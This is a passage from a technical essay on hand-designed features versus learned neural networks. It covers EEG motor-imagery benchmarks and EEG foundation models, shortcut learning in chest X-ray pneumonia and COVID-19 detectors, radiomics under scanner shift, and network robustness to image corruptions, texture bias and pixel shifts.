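The shallow network was the best network on all three tasks, but a network had the highest score in only one of the 25 task-dataset comparisons. In the benchmark, the shallow network again beat filter-bank CSP on the competition recordings, 72.5% to 66.5%. But Schirrmeister and colleagues had not compared it with Riemannian methods. One of these also scored 72%, and another scored 78% using the method from *Classification of BCI-EEG based on augmented covariance matrix* (2023), which adds delayed copies of the signals before computing the covariances.

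In the six datasets with all movements, the gap varies with the number of trials. The Riemannian method here is the linear classifier on flattened matrices.

| Dataset | Electrodes | Trials per class and session | Riemannian | Shallow network | EEGNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexMI | 16 | 20 | 69.8% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| PhysionetMI | 64 | 23 | 59.9% | 41.9% | 29.0% |
| Zhou2016 | 14 | 50 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
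| BCI Competition | 22 | 72 | 72.4% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| Weibo2014 | 60 | 79 | 63.8% | 48.9% | 35.4% |
| High-Gamma | 128 | 241 | 85.5% | 85.1% | 77.0% |

With about 20 trials, the shallow network is 18 to 20 points behind, and with 241 it has caught up. Other factors matter too, since the gap is 15 points on Weibo2014 but absent on Zhou2016, which has fewer trials. Weibo2014 has four times as many electrodes and seven classes instead of three, so there is more to learn. Chevallier and colleagues conclude that networks typically need more than 150 trials per class, although the three best networks did reasonably well with 50.

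The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Chevallier and colleagues tuned the settings of many of the CSP and Riemannian methods on the training trials, but ran the networks with the settings from the networks' original papers and without altered copies of the data. On small image sets, tuning alone raised a standard network's accuracy by about 12 points. Similar gains here would close much of the gap on some datasets, but would not close the gap of 18 to 20 points on the smallest ones.

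The designed features also worked well only with a trained classifier. The nearest-mean classifier averaged 68.6 on left and right hands, below CSP and the shallow network. On High-Gamma, it got only 52.0% right, against 85.5% for the linear classifier on flattened matrices. A covariance matrix for 128 electrodes has 8,256 separate entries, and a four-second trial provides only 2,000 time points to estimate them. The nearest-mean classifier uses all of these noisy entries, while a linear classifier can learn to give little weight to many of them.

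Riemannian methods also had the best average scores on the P300 and on flickering lights, but on these tasks MOABB compared them only with other hand-designed methods. Its results therefore don't contradict Lawhern and colleagues' finding that networks do better on the P300.

### Why convolution helps less here

A convolutional layer that slid across the scalp would treat a pattern the same way wherever it appeared, but the location matters for imagined hand movements. The same weakening of a rhythm indicates the left hand on one side of the head and the right hand on the other, so pooling over the whole scalp would discard the information needed to tell them apart. A small kernel would also be a poor fit, because each electrode records a mixture of sources, and separating one from the others can require electrodes on both sides of the head.

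Convolution's assumptions fit much better along the time axis. A rhythm means the same thing half a second later, and its exact phase hardly matters. But the frequencies of interest are already known fairly well, so learning the time kernels gains little over fixed filters. The difficult part is combining the electrodes, and the networks are fully connected across them.

The labels contain little information about that combination. In the smallest MOABB dataset, a classifier trains on 16 trials per class. A label for one of four possible movements provides at most two bits, while a four-second trial at 250 measurements per second contains 1,000 voltages from every electrode. Covariance matrices use these voltages to describe the mixed signal without any labels, so the classifier needs labels only to learn which differences between matrices distinguish the classes. A network trained from scratch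 also has to learn to measure the strength of a rhythm from the same few labels, unless its designers build this in.

That may explain why the shallow network did better than EEGNet in MOABB, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters on the competition recordings. The shallow network squares, averages and takes a logarithm, so it computes the strength of a rhythm from the start. Chevallier and colleagues suggest instead that the networks' results differed because developers had tested and tuned some networks more thoroughly.

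### Pretraining on other people's brains

Recordings from other people and other tasks are much easier to get than labelled trials from one user. Since about 2021, researchers have used these recordings to pretrain large networks called EEG foundation models. Most are transformers, and most are pretrained without labels, much as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn from speech.

The first independent comparisons found only small gains. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) found that LaBraM, one of the best-known models, slightly outperformed standard networks but had over 2,000 times as many trainable parameters as EEGNet. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of Large Brainwave Foundation Models*, also found only marginal gains when they tested such models only on new people and took care to exclude signals, such as artefacts, that could give away the answer.

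Accuracy depends heavily on which pretrained model is used. On the BCI Competition recordings, *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) reports balanced accuracies of 26 to 55% for four pretrained models and 31 to 48% for four networks trained from scratch. Guessing would give 25%. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) found that how well each pretraining method works depends strongly on dataset size and architecture.

Some model builders have responded with their own benchmarks. In *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?*, Yang and colleagues (2026) considered it unclear whether these models had an advantage over classical methods, so they built a simple transformer, pretrained on more than 8 million EEG segments, to test this. They called for larger shared datasets and fairer comparisons. In *Toward OpenEEG-Bench*, Guetschel, Aristimunha and colleagues (2026) also argue that published results are hard to compare because each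 group prepares, splits and fine-tunes its data differently.

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Chen and colleagues compared 30 pretrained models, including their own HEAR models, with 25 others on 57 tasks, and excluded results where a model's pretraining data included the test dataset. Pretrained models performed best on most tasks. They ranked the models separately for bipolar recordings, which measure the voltage between pairs of scalp electrodes, and for all other recordings. Two models from other groups ranked first, BIOT on the bipolar recordings and REVE on the others, where HEAR was also among the best.

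However, 24 of the 25 competitors were deep networks, and the only traditional method was a sleep-staging program. The benchmark included neither CSP nor the Riemannian classifiers that did best in MOABB. It shows that pretrained models now outperform EEGNet and similar networks, but not that they beat the best hand-designed features on imagined movement.

Chen and colleagues also trained ten of the architectures with and without pretraining. Pretraining raised the average score by only 0.4 points with 2% of the labelled training data, and by 8.2 points with all of it. They explain that the pretrained features need enough labels to adapt them to each task. On Caltech-101, by contrast, features learned from ImageNet had helped most when labels were scarcest, with only a new linear classifier trained on top. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of twelve pretrained EEG models,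 training only a linear classifier was worse than retraining the whole network for every model. Specialised networks trained from scratch still sometimes beat the pretrained models. For now, pretraining seems to help least when labels are scarce, which is the situation users of brain-computer interfaces most often face.

Larger models have not solved this problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, REVE's smaller version did better than its larger one. More pretraining data helped more consistently. They pretrained the smaller version on 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings. Compared with 600 hours, 30,000 hours raised its average score by 6.7 points when it was fine-tuned and tested on the same people, and by 4.2 points when it was tested on new people.

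## Chest X-rays: networks that recognise the hospital

Pneumonia usually shows on a chest X-ray as a cloudy patch in the lungs. Researchers had trained convolutional networks to find it, but had tested them on X-rays from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, also tested such networks on X-rays from other hospitals, which is called external validation. An internal test uses new patients from the training hospitals.

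### Three hospital systems

| Hospital system | X-rays | Average age | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 50 | 1.0% |

The pneumonia rates differ partly because the patients were different. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also contributed to the difference, because Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia even if a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

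Zech and colleagues further trained a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and with about seven million parameters, on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it.

| Training pictures | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
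|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network that scored 0.931 on the pooled test scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately, about the same as networks trained on one hospital. The pooled score is higher because most of the comparisons behind it are between patients from different hospitals. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. So in nearly three quarters of the comparisons, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861.

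At Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815. That was the best of the three networks, so pooling the data did no visible harm there, but it was far below the network's score on the internal test. Zech and colleagues set the threshold in each test to catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network then raised a false alarm for 29% of patients without pneumonia in the internal test and 77% at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia pictures, so the scores there are uncertain by about 0.07 to 0.08 either way.

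Zech and colleagues trained another network only to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was correct for 99.95% of the test X-rays from NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One strong cue was the metal letter that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the letters wouldn't have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression could leave cues throughout an image.

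Training and using a network in a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test pictures. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the pictures by hand. The pneumonia rate was 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department, so a network could use the type of machine as a cue for pneumonia.

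### Changing the disease rates

The three hospitals differ in many ways, so these results don't prove that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score. Zech and colleagues therefore drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The "hospital alone" column, calculated from these rates, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia using only the patient's hospital.

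| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the internal and external scores agree. The more the rates differ, the better the network does internally and the worse it does at Indiana. The gap is statistically significant in all four unequal groups, though the decline at Indiana is less certain on its own, again because of the 39 cases. Since the network, the hospitals and the number of pictures stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the unequal rates cause the gap.

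### Why training favours the marker

Suppose a training set has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 with pneumonia and 500 without. Hospital A supplied 475 of the X-rays with pneumonia and 25 of those without, and all of its X-rays have a metal letter in the corner. Hospital B supplied the rest and doesn't use letters. At both hospitals, 75% of the X-rays with pneumonia show a cloudy patch, as do 25% of those without.

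A simple classifier could give each cue a weight. Let $m$ be +1 if the letter is present and −1 if not, and let $c$ be the same for the cloudy patch. The weights that fit the training set best are the logarithms of each cue's odds of being right:

$$\text{score}=\ln\!\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)m+\ln\!\left(\frac{0.75}{0.25}\right)c\approx 2.94\,m+1.10\,c$$

A positive score means pneumonia. The letter always outweighs the patch, so the patch never changes the answer. A third hospital, which uses no letters, then starts using the classifier. Half of its patients have pneumonia.

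| Rule | Errors on the training set | Errors at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 5% | 50% |
| Cloudy patch only | 25% | 25% |
| Best combination | 5% | 50% |

At the third hospital, the best combination declares every patient healthy.

Gradient descent also learns the letter first. Let $y_i$ be the label of picture $i$, +1 or −1, and $p_i$ the probability that the classifier currently gives to the correct label. The push on the patch's weight is

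$$g_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,c_i\,(1-p_i)$$

With both weights at zero, every $p_i$ is 0.5, and the push is 0.25 on the patch's weight and 0.45 on the letter's. Once the letter's weight reaches 2.94, the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 95% on most pictures, and the push on the patch's weight falls to about 0.05. Similarly, once a network relies on the marker, training does little to teach it what pneumonia looks like.

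Someone who designs a measurement of cloudiness in the lungs leaves out the letter. A rule based on cloudiness is wrong 25% of the time at every hospital, but on an internal test it makes five times as many errors as a rule based on the letter. Training only reduces a network's error on the data it has, so nothing in the procedure favours cloudiness over the letter.

In the example, the missing letter lowers every score at the third hospital equally, so the combination still ranks patients there as well as the patch alone does, and only the threshold is wrong. Real networks can also rank patients less accurately, either because they have learned the medical signs less well or because markers vary within the new hospital.

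### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so researchers often took them from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 NIH X-rays as negatives. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in an article from the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where all three worked. The usual remedies fail because a network trained to ignore the source would also have to ignore the disease.

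A second dataset seemed safer because its 1,596 positives and 96,270 negatives came from the same region of Spain. But the negatives still came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positives came from several hospitals.

Networks trained on either dataset did well on new pictures from that dataset and much worse on the other. The network trained on the first dataset lost half of its predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations, but the gap persisted when they counted Spanish pictures as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them. It was no smaller with AlexNet trained from scratch, or with a logistic regression on fixed features from ImageNet. No X-ray had influenced the ImageNet features, so the problem can arise even when features aren't learned from X-rays. General features can already contain traces of where a picture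 came from, and the classifier only has to give them weight.

DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. But they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges and corners of the X-ray, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally use any of these to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to alter negative X-rays until they looked positive, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, along with the markers and the edges of the X-ray.

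DeGrave and colleagues then edited pictures by hand to test these cues directly.

| Change | Effect on the predicted odds of COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Marker from a positive picture put into a negative one | about 1,000,000 times higher |
| Marker from a negative picture put into a positive one | about 280 times lower |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative picture | about 700 times higher |

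These are single examples, but in each test at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The shoulders mattered because patients in the positive X-rays tended to appear higher in the frame.

External validation can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, at new hospitals. If either is also related to the disease there, it raises the external score. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) calls the drain a typical shortcut for this diagnosis. A network that detects drains could score well at every hospital yet miss untreated patients, who have no drain and most need the diagnosis.

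The systematic review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* found 2,212 studies of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans, kept 415 after a first screening and examined the 62 that passed a quality check. None of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biases or both. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason for the shortage of usable models. The Allen School reports that at least one detector, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it's unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

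A network's performance can drop even between datasets from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 detector on one set of patients and got an AUC of 0.76. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

### Cropping to the lungs

An obvious defence is to remove everything except the lungs, as the designer in the example did. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested how much information about an image's source this removes. They took 100,000 X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish, and converted them to the same size and file format. Then they removed different parts of the images and trained networks to identify which collection each X-ray came from. Guessing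 would be right 25% of the time. The F1 scores below are close to accuracy because the four classes are equally large.

| What remained | AlexNet | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung area, with the top corners blacked out | 97.8% | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| Heart and lungs only | 95.5% | 99.0% | 91.6% |
| Outlines of the organs | 86.3% | 88.6% | 61.3% |

Removing the corners and everything outside the heart and lungs barely made the collection harder to identify. ResNet50 still identified it nearly nine times in ten from the outlines alone, which contain no brightness or texture. Dack and Dai suggest that hidden differences between the patient groups may explain this, and posture could also contribute. If so, a hand-designed measurement such as the width of the heart would contain some of the same information. The experiment shows that a network can detect the source, but not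 that a network trained to diagnose a disease would rely on it.

Studies of actual diagnosis found that cropping helps in part. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolates the lungs before it classifies the picture. Its heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but the choice of database still biased the results. Cropping cannot remove shortcuts that have no specific location, such as differences in sharpness and contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found these differences between positive and negative pictures in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets assembled by medical professionals, so careful collection can prevent at least these two.

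People who know which shortcut to expect can also train a network to avoid it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) penalised a network for features that revealed the direction of the X-ray beam, which improved its results at outside hospitals.

Changing the type of network seems to have less effect. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven architectures on each of the same four collections, using only pictures with the same beam direction. Results were substantially worse on the collections not used for training, and no architecture was consistently robust. The assumptions behind convolution are therefore probably not the main cause. They offer no protection either, because a shared kernel is good at detecting small patterns that look the same in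 every picture, such as a metal letter.

### Radiomics

Radiomics is the modern form of hand-designed features in medical imaging. A program outlines an organ or tumour and computes its shape, brightness and texture with fixed formulas. A trained classifier then uses these numbers as input. Researchers have applied radiomics to chest scans, for example to judge whether a spot in the lung is harmless. *Radiomics analysis in medical imaging research*, a review, advises external validation for these models too.

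The formulas are fixed, but their results depend on the scanner. Suppose a texture feature measures the variance in brightness, and the true values are 9 for healthy tissue and 16 for scarred tissue. One scanner adds noise with a variance of 4, and another adds 16. Scarred tissue measures 20 on the first scanner and healthy tissue measures 25 on the second, so a threshold learned on the first would classify healthy tissue on the second as scarred.

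Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, compared designed and learned features on 460 MRI examinations of scarred livers from three scanners. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used 198 radiomic features, while a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet learned from the images. Each score is the chance of correctly ranking two patients from the same scanner by the severity of their scarring, so recognising the scanner can't raise it directly. The last column shows how often a separate classifier could name the scanner from each set of features. Always guessing the most common scanner would be right half the time.

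| Features | All scanners in training | New scanner | Scanner named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiomic | 0.723 | 0.561 | 95.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.750 | 0.646 | 83.9% |

When the training data included all scanners, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On a new scanner, the radiomic forest did significantly worse, which is the opposite of what one would expect if fixed formulas protected against shortcuts.

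Pritha and colleagues also tried harmonisation, which matches the average and spread of every feature across scanners, but a classifier could still identify the scanner almost perfectly. A logistic regression on the harmonised features scored 0.643 on new scanners, level with the ConvNeXt, so the choice of a forest may partly explain the earlier poor result. However, Pritha and colleagues picked that combination after seeing results for each scanner. The ConvNeXt also had an advantage, because they had used one of the three scanners to guide its development, but leaving that scanner out didn't change the conclusions.

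A software error in the same project shows how a designed feature can turn into a shortcut. The radiomic features were meant to describe only the liver, but in 115 examinations the program cut out an area that missed it, and nearly all the features became zero. On two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, the most severe stage, while none of the 22 on the third scanner did. A forest trained on the first two scanners could learn that zeros mean cirrhosis, and its AUC for cirrhosis on the third was 0.171, far worse than guessing. With all three scanners in training, the AUC was 0.726, and the error stayed hidden.

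### Large pretrained models

Hospitals increasingly use large pretrained models as fixed feature extractors, much as researchers used AlexNet on Caltech-101. These models were trained on images from many sources, which gives some reason to hope that their features do not depend on the scanner.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested 18 public models on chest X-rays from 79 sites. A linear classifier trained on a model's features correctly identified the X-ray machine's manufacturer 85.7% of the time on average, from 15 possibilities, and the institution 46.6% of the time, from 37. Always choosing the most common answer would be correct 31.9% of the time for manufacturer and 20.3% for institution.

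Other kinds of medical image give the same result. According to *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), all ten models in a study of tissue slides strongly encoded the medical centre, and their mistakes were linked to it. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) could identify the scanner from the features of all 11 blood-cell models it tested. Pretraining may not be the cause, because *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found traces of the site in the features of brain-scan networks before any pretraining, much as random kernels had produced usable features on Caltech-101.

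A model that encodes the scanner doesn't necessarily fail on a new one. Across the blood-cell models, the drop in accuracy on other datasets had almost no relation to how easily a classifier could identify the scanner. Pritha and colleagues found no reliable relation on liver scans either. They also tested Phikon, a model pretrained on tissue slides, on slides from four hospitals. A classifier could identify the hospital from Phikon's features almost perfectly, yet a tumour detector built on those features had an AUC of 0.977 at hospitals left out of training. Standardising the features within each hospital lowered the AUC to 0.929.

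Phikon did well because its features for tumours were much the same from one patient to the next. Pritha and colleagues took the average difference between tumour and normal tissue on a single slide and used it to rank patches from other patients' slides. The ranking had an AUC of 0.842 with Phikon's features, against 0.608 with those of DINOv2, a general model pretrained on ordinary photographs.

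Some training methods can reduce the influence of the scanner without losing the medical signal. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) added a small trained layer on top of five tissue models to make their features more alike across scanners. Predictions then varied less between scanners, and the models became better at predicting changes in EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer treatment.

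## Corrupted pictures and wrong labels

The metal letter on an X-ray misled networks because it was correlated with the diagnosis. Noise causes errors even though it has no such correlation with the label. Noise in the pixels does the most harm when a network trained on clean pictures has to classify damaged ones. Wrong labels interfere with training, because the labels determine which features the network learns.

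### People and networks on distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and three convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures recognised photographs distorted in twelve ways. Most distortions increased in steps from mild to severe. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

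The networks did as well as people on grey pictures and on pictures with swapped colours. People did slightly better at low contrast, and much better when the pictures were blurred, rotated or had random noise in every pixel. As the distortions got worse, the networks also increasingly gave the same few answers; with strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of distorted picture. Each network was far more accurate than people on the distortion it was trained on, so a convolutional network can cope with heavy noise if its training includes that noise. But this accuracy did not carry over to other distortions, even similar ones. Uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, looks much like salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white, to a person, but a network trained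 on either one was close to guessing on the other. Even a network trained on eight kinds of distortion at once got only 11 to 14% right on whichever of these two was left out of its training, compared with over 70% for a network trained only on that one.

One possible reason is that the two kinds of noise are best removed by different filters. Suppose five neighbouring pixels should all have a brightness of 5, and salt-and-pepper noise turns them into 5, 5, 10, 5 and 5. The median is still 5, while the average is 6. With uniform noise, all five pixels are slightly wrong, and the average is better because its error has less than half the variance of the median's. A network that has learned something like a median would then be badly prepared for uniform noise, and one that has learned something like an average would be badly prepared for salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues did not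 test this explanation, but they did point out that nobody can train a network on every possible distortion.

### A benchmark for corrupted pictures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test for this problem. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation pictures, each at five strengths. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects such as snow and fog, and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Networks should not be trained on these corruptions before being tested.

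Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, which is 100% for AlexNet. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, so it measures how much error the corruption adds. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 44% to 80% and a newer network's from 24% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or about 78%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is 38/36, or about 106%, because the corruption raised its error by 38 percentage points and AlexNet's by 36.

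| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The later designs in the table, also convolutional, did improve it. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones, and larger versions of the same design were more robust than smaller ones. An old hand-designed step also helped a little. When Hendrycks and Dietterich evened out each picture's local contrast with a fixed formula and briefly retrained ResNet-50 on the results, its mCE fell to 74.5%.

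Newer models still lose accuracy on corrupted pictures. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures, averaged 25.7% accuracy on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 55.0% when only the brightness had changed and 13.0% with Gaussian noise. A method that adapts the model to the test pictures as they arrive raised the average to 26.3% but did not improve accuracy on Gaussian noise. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large pretrained models from OpenAI and Meta on nine everyday alterations, such as JPEG compression and changes in contrast. The models were generally not robust, but further training made them more robust without making them less useful. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025),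 a review, also calls robustness a persistent challenge for such models.

Current models are hard to rank because the tests differ. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 corruptions to models that answer questions about pictures. Its most robust model on one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-30B, made 62.9% as many errors as a reference model, but a different model came first on the other set. The reference model isn't AlexNet, so the 62.9% can't be compared with the percentages in the table. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) notes that robustness to one corruption often comes with robustness to another, so a benchmark with several similar corruptions in effect counts the same ability more than once. Accuracy on clean pictures is also a poor guide to robustness. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the two were only weakly correlated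 in a benchmark of 14 corruptions.

### Texture and shape

Random noise changes the fine texture throughout a picture but leaves large outlines mostly intact, so a network that relies on texture should lose more accuracy than one that relies on shape. To measure this reliance, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked people and networks to name the object in 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures with a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another.

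| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common, since many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 in which each unit could depend on at most 9×9 pixels, too few to show the outline of most objects. It still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. Small patches of fur or feathers evidently contain a lot of information about the class.

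To remove the texture cue, every ImageNet picture was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The ResNet-50 version limited to 9×9 pixels reached 10.0% on the repainted pictures, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%. When shape and texture conflicted, that ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 81% of the time. Its architecture was unchanged, so convolution allows a preference for texture but does not force it.

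Training on ordinary and repainted pictures together cut ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.5 points. Further training on ordinary pictures more than recovered that loss. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the added robustness to the use of shape. That is plausible, but the repainted pictures also exposed the network to many unfamiliar textures, which might have helped even if it relied no more on shape. However, a network trained only on the repainted pictures was more sensitive to blur, perhaps because it relied on sharp edges.

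### Designed texture features under noise

Noise is also a problem for hand-designed texture features. The local binary pattern, or LBP, compares a pixel with its eight neighbours and writes a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for each that is darker. A histogram of these eight-digit codes describes the texture. Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the codes unchanged, but noise can change a code completely. For example, if all nine pixels in a patch are 5, the code is 11111111, but if noise raises the centre to 6, the code becomes 00000000.

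*Median Robust Extended Local Binary Pattern for Texture Classification* (Liu, Lao and colleagues, 2016) introduced MRELBP, a feature that replaces the single pixels in these comparisons with the medians of small regions. The median of the patch is 5 with or without the damaged pixel, so the code stays the same.

Liu, Fieguth and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of LBP and Deep Texture Descriptors with a New Robustness Benchmark*, tested many versions of LBP and several kinds of network features. MRELBP performed best overall, but features from a convolutional network, pooled into Fisher vectors, did better where a texture's appearance varied greatly. They also found that most of the methods were sensitive to degraded pictures, so a fixed formula does not guarantee robustness.

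The overall result covers several difficulties besides noise, and four of MRELBP's six inventors also took part in the benchmark. Still, in this case people who knew how noise affects a feature could design out that weakness without any noisy training pictures. The survey *From BoW to CNN* (2018) reports that LBP features work well when training data is limited, and that they then significantly outperform learned features, including those from deep networks.

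*FLEX-LBP* (2026) combines the two approaches in a learned version of LBP, which was more accurate than MRELBP and the other hand-designed versions on five of six texture collections. The comparison did not measure resistance to noise.

### Shifts by a single pixel

A shift is the one change that a convolutional network should handle by design, but pooling that skips positions breaks exact equivariance, as the first section mentioned. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example of how much this can matter. The input is a row of eight samples that wraps around at the ends, and the second column shifts it one step to the left. Max pooling takes the larger value of each neighbouring pair and then keeps every second result.

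| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger value of each neighbouring pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Blurred first, then every second value | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

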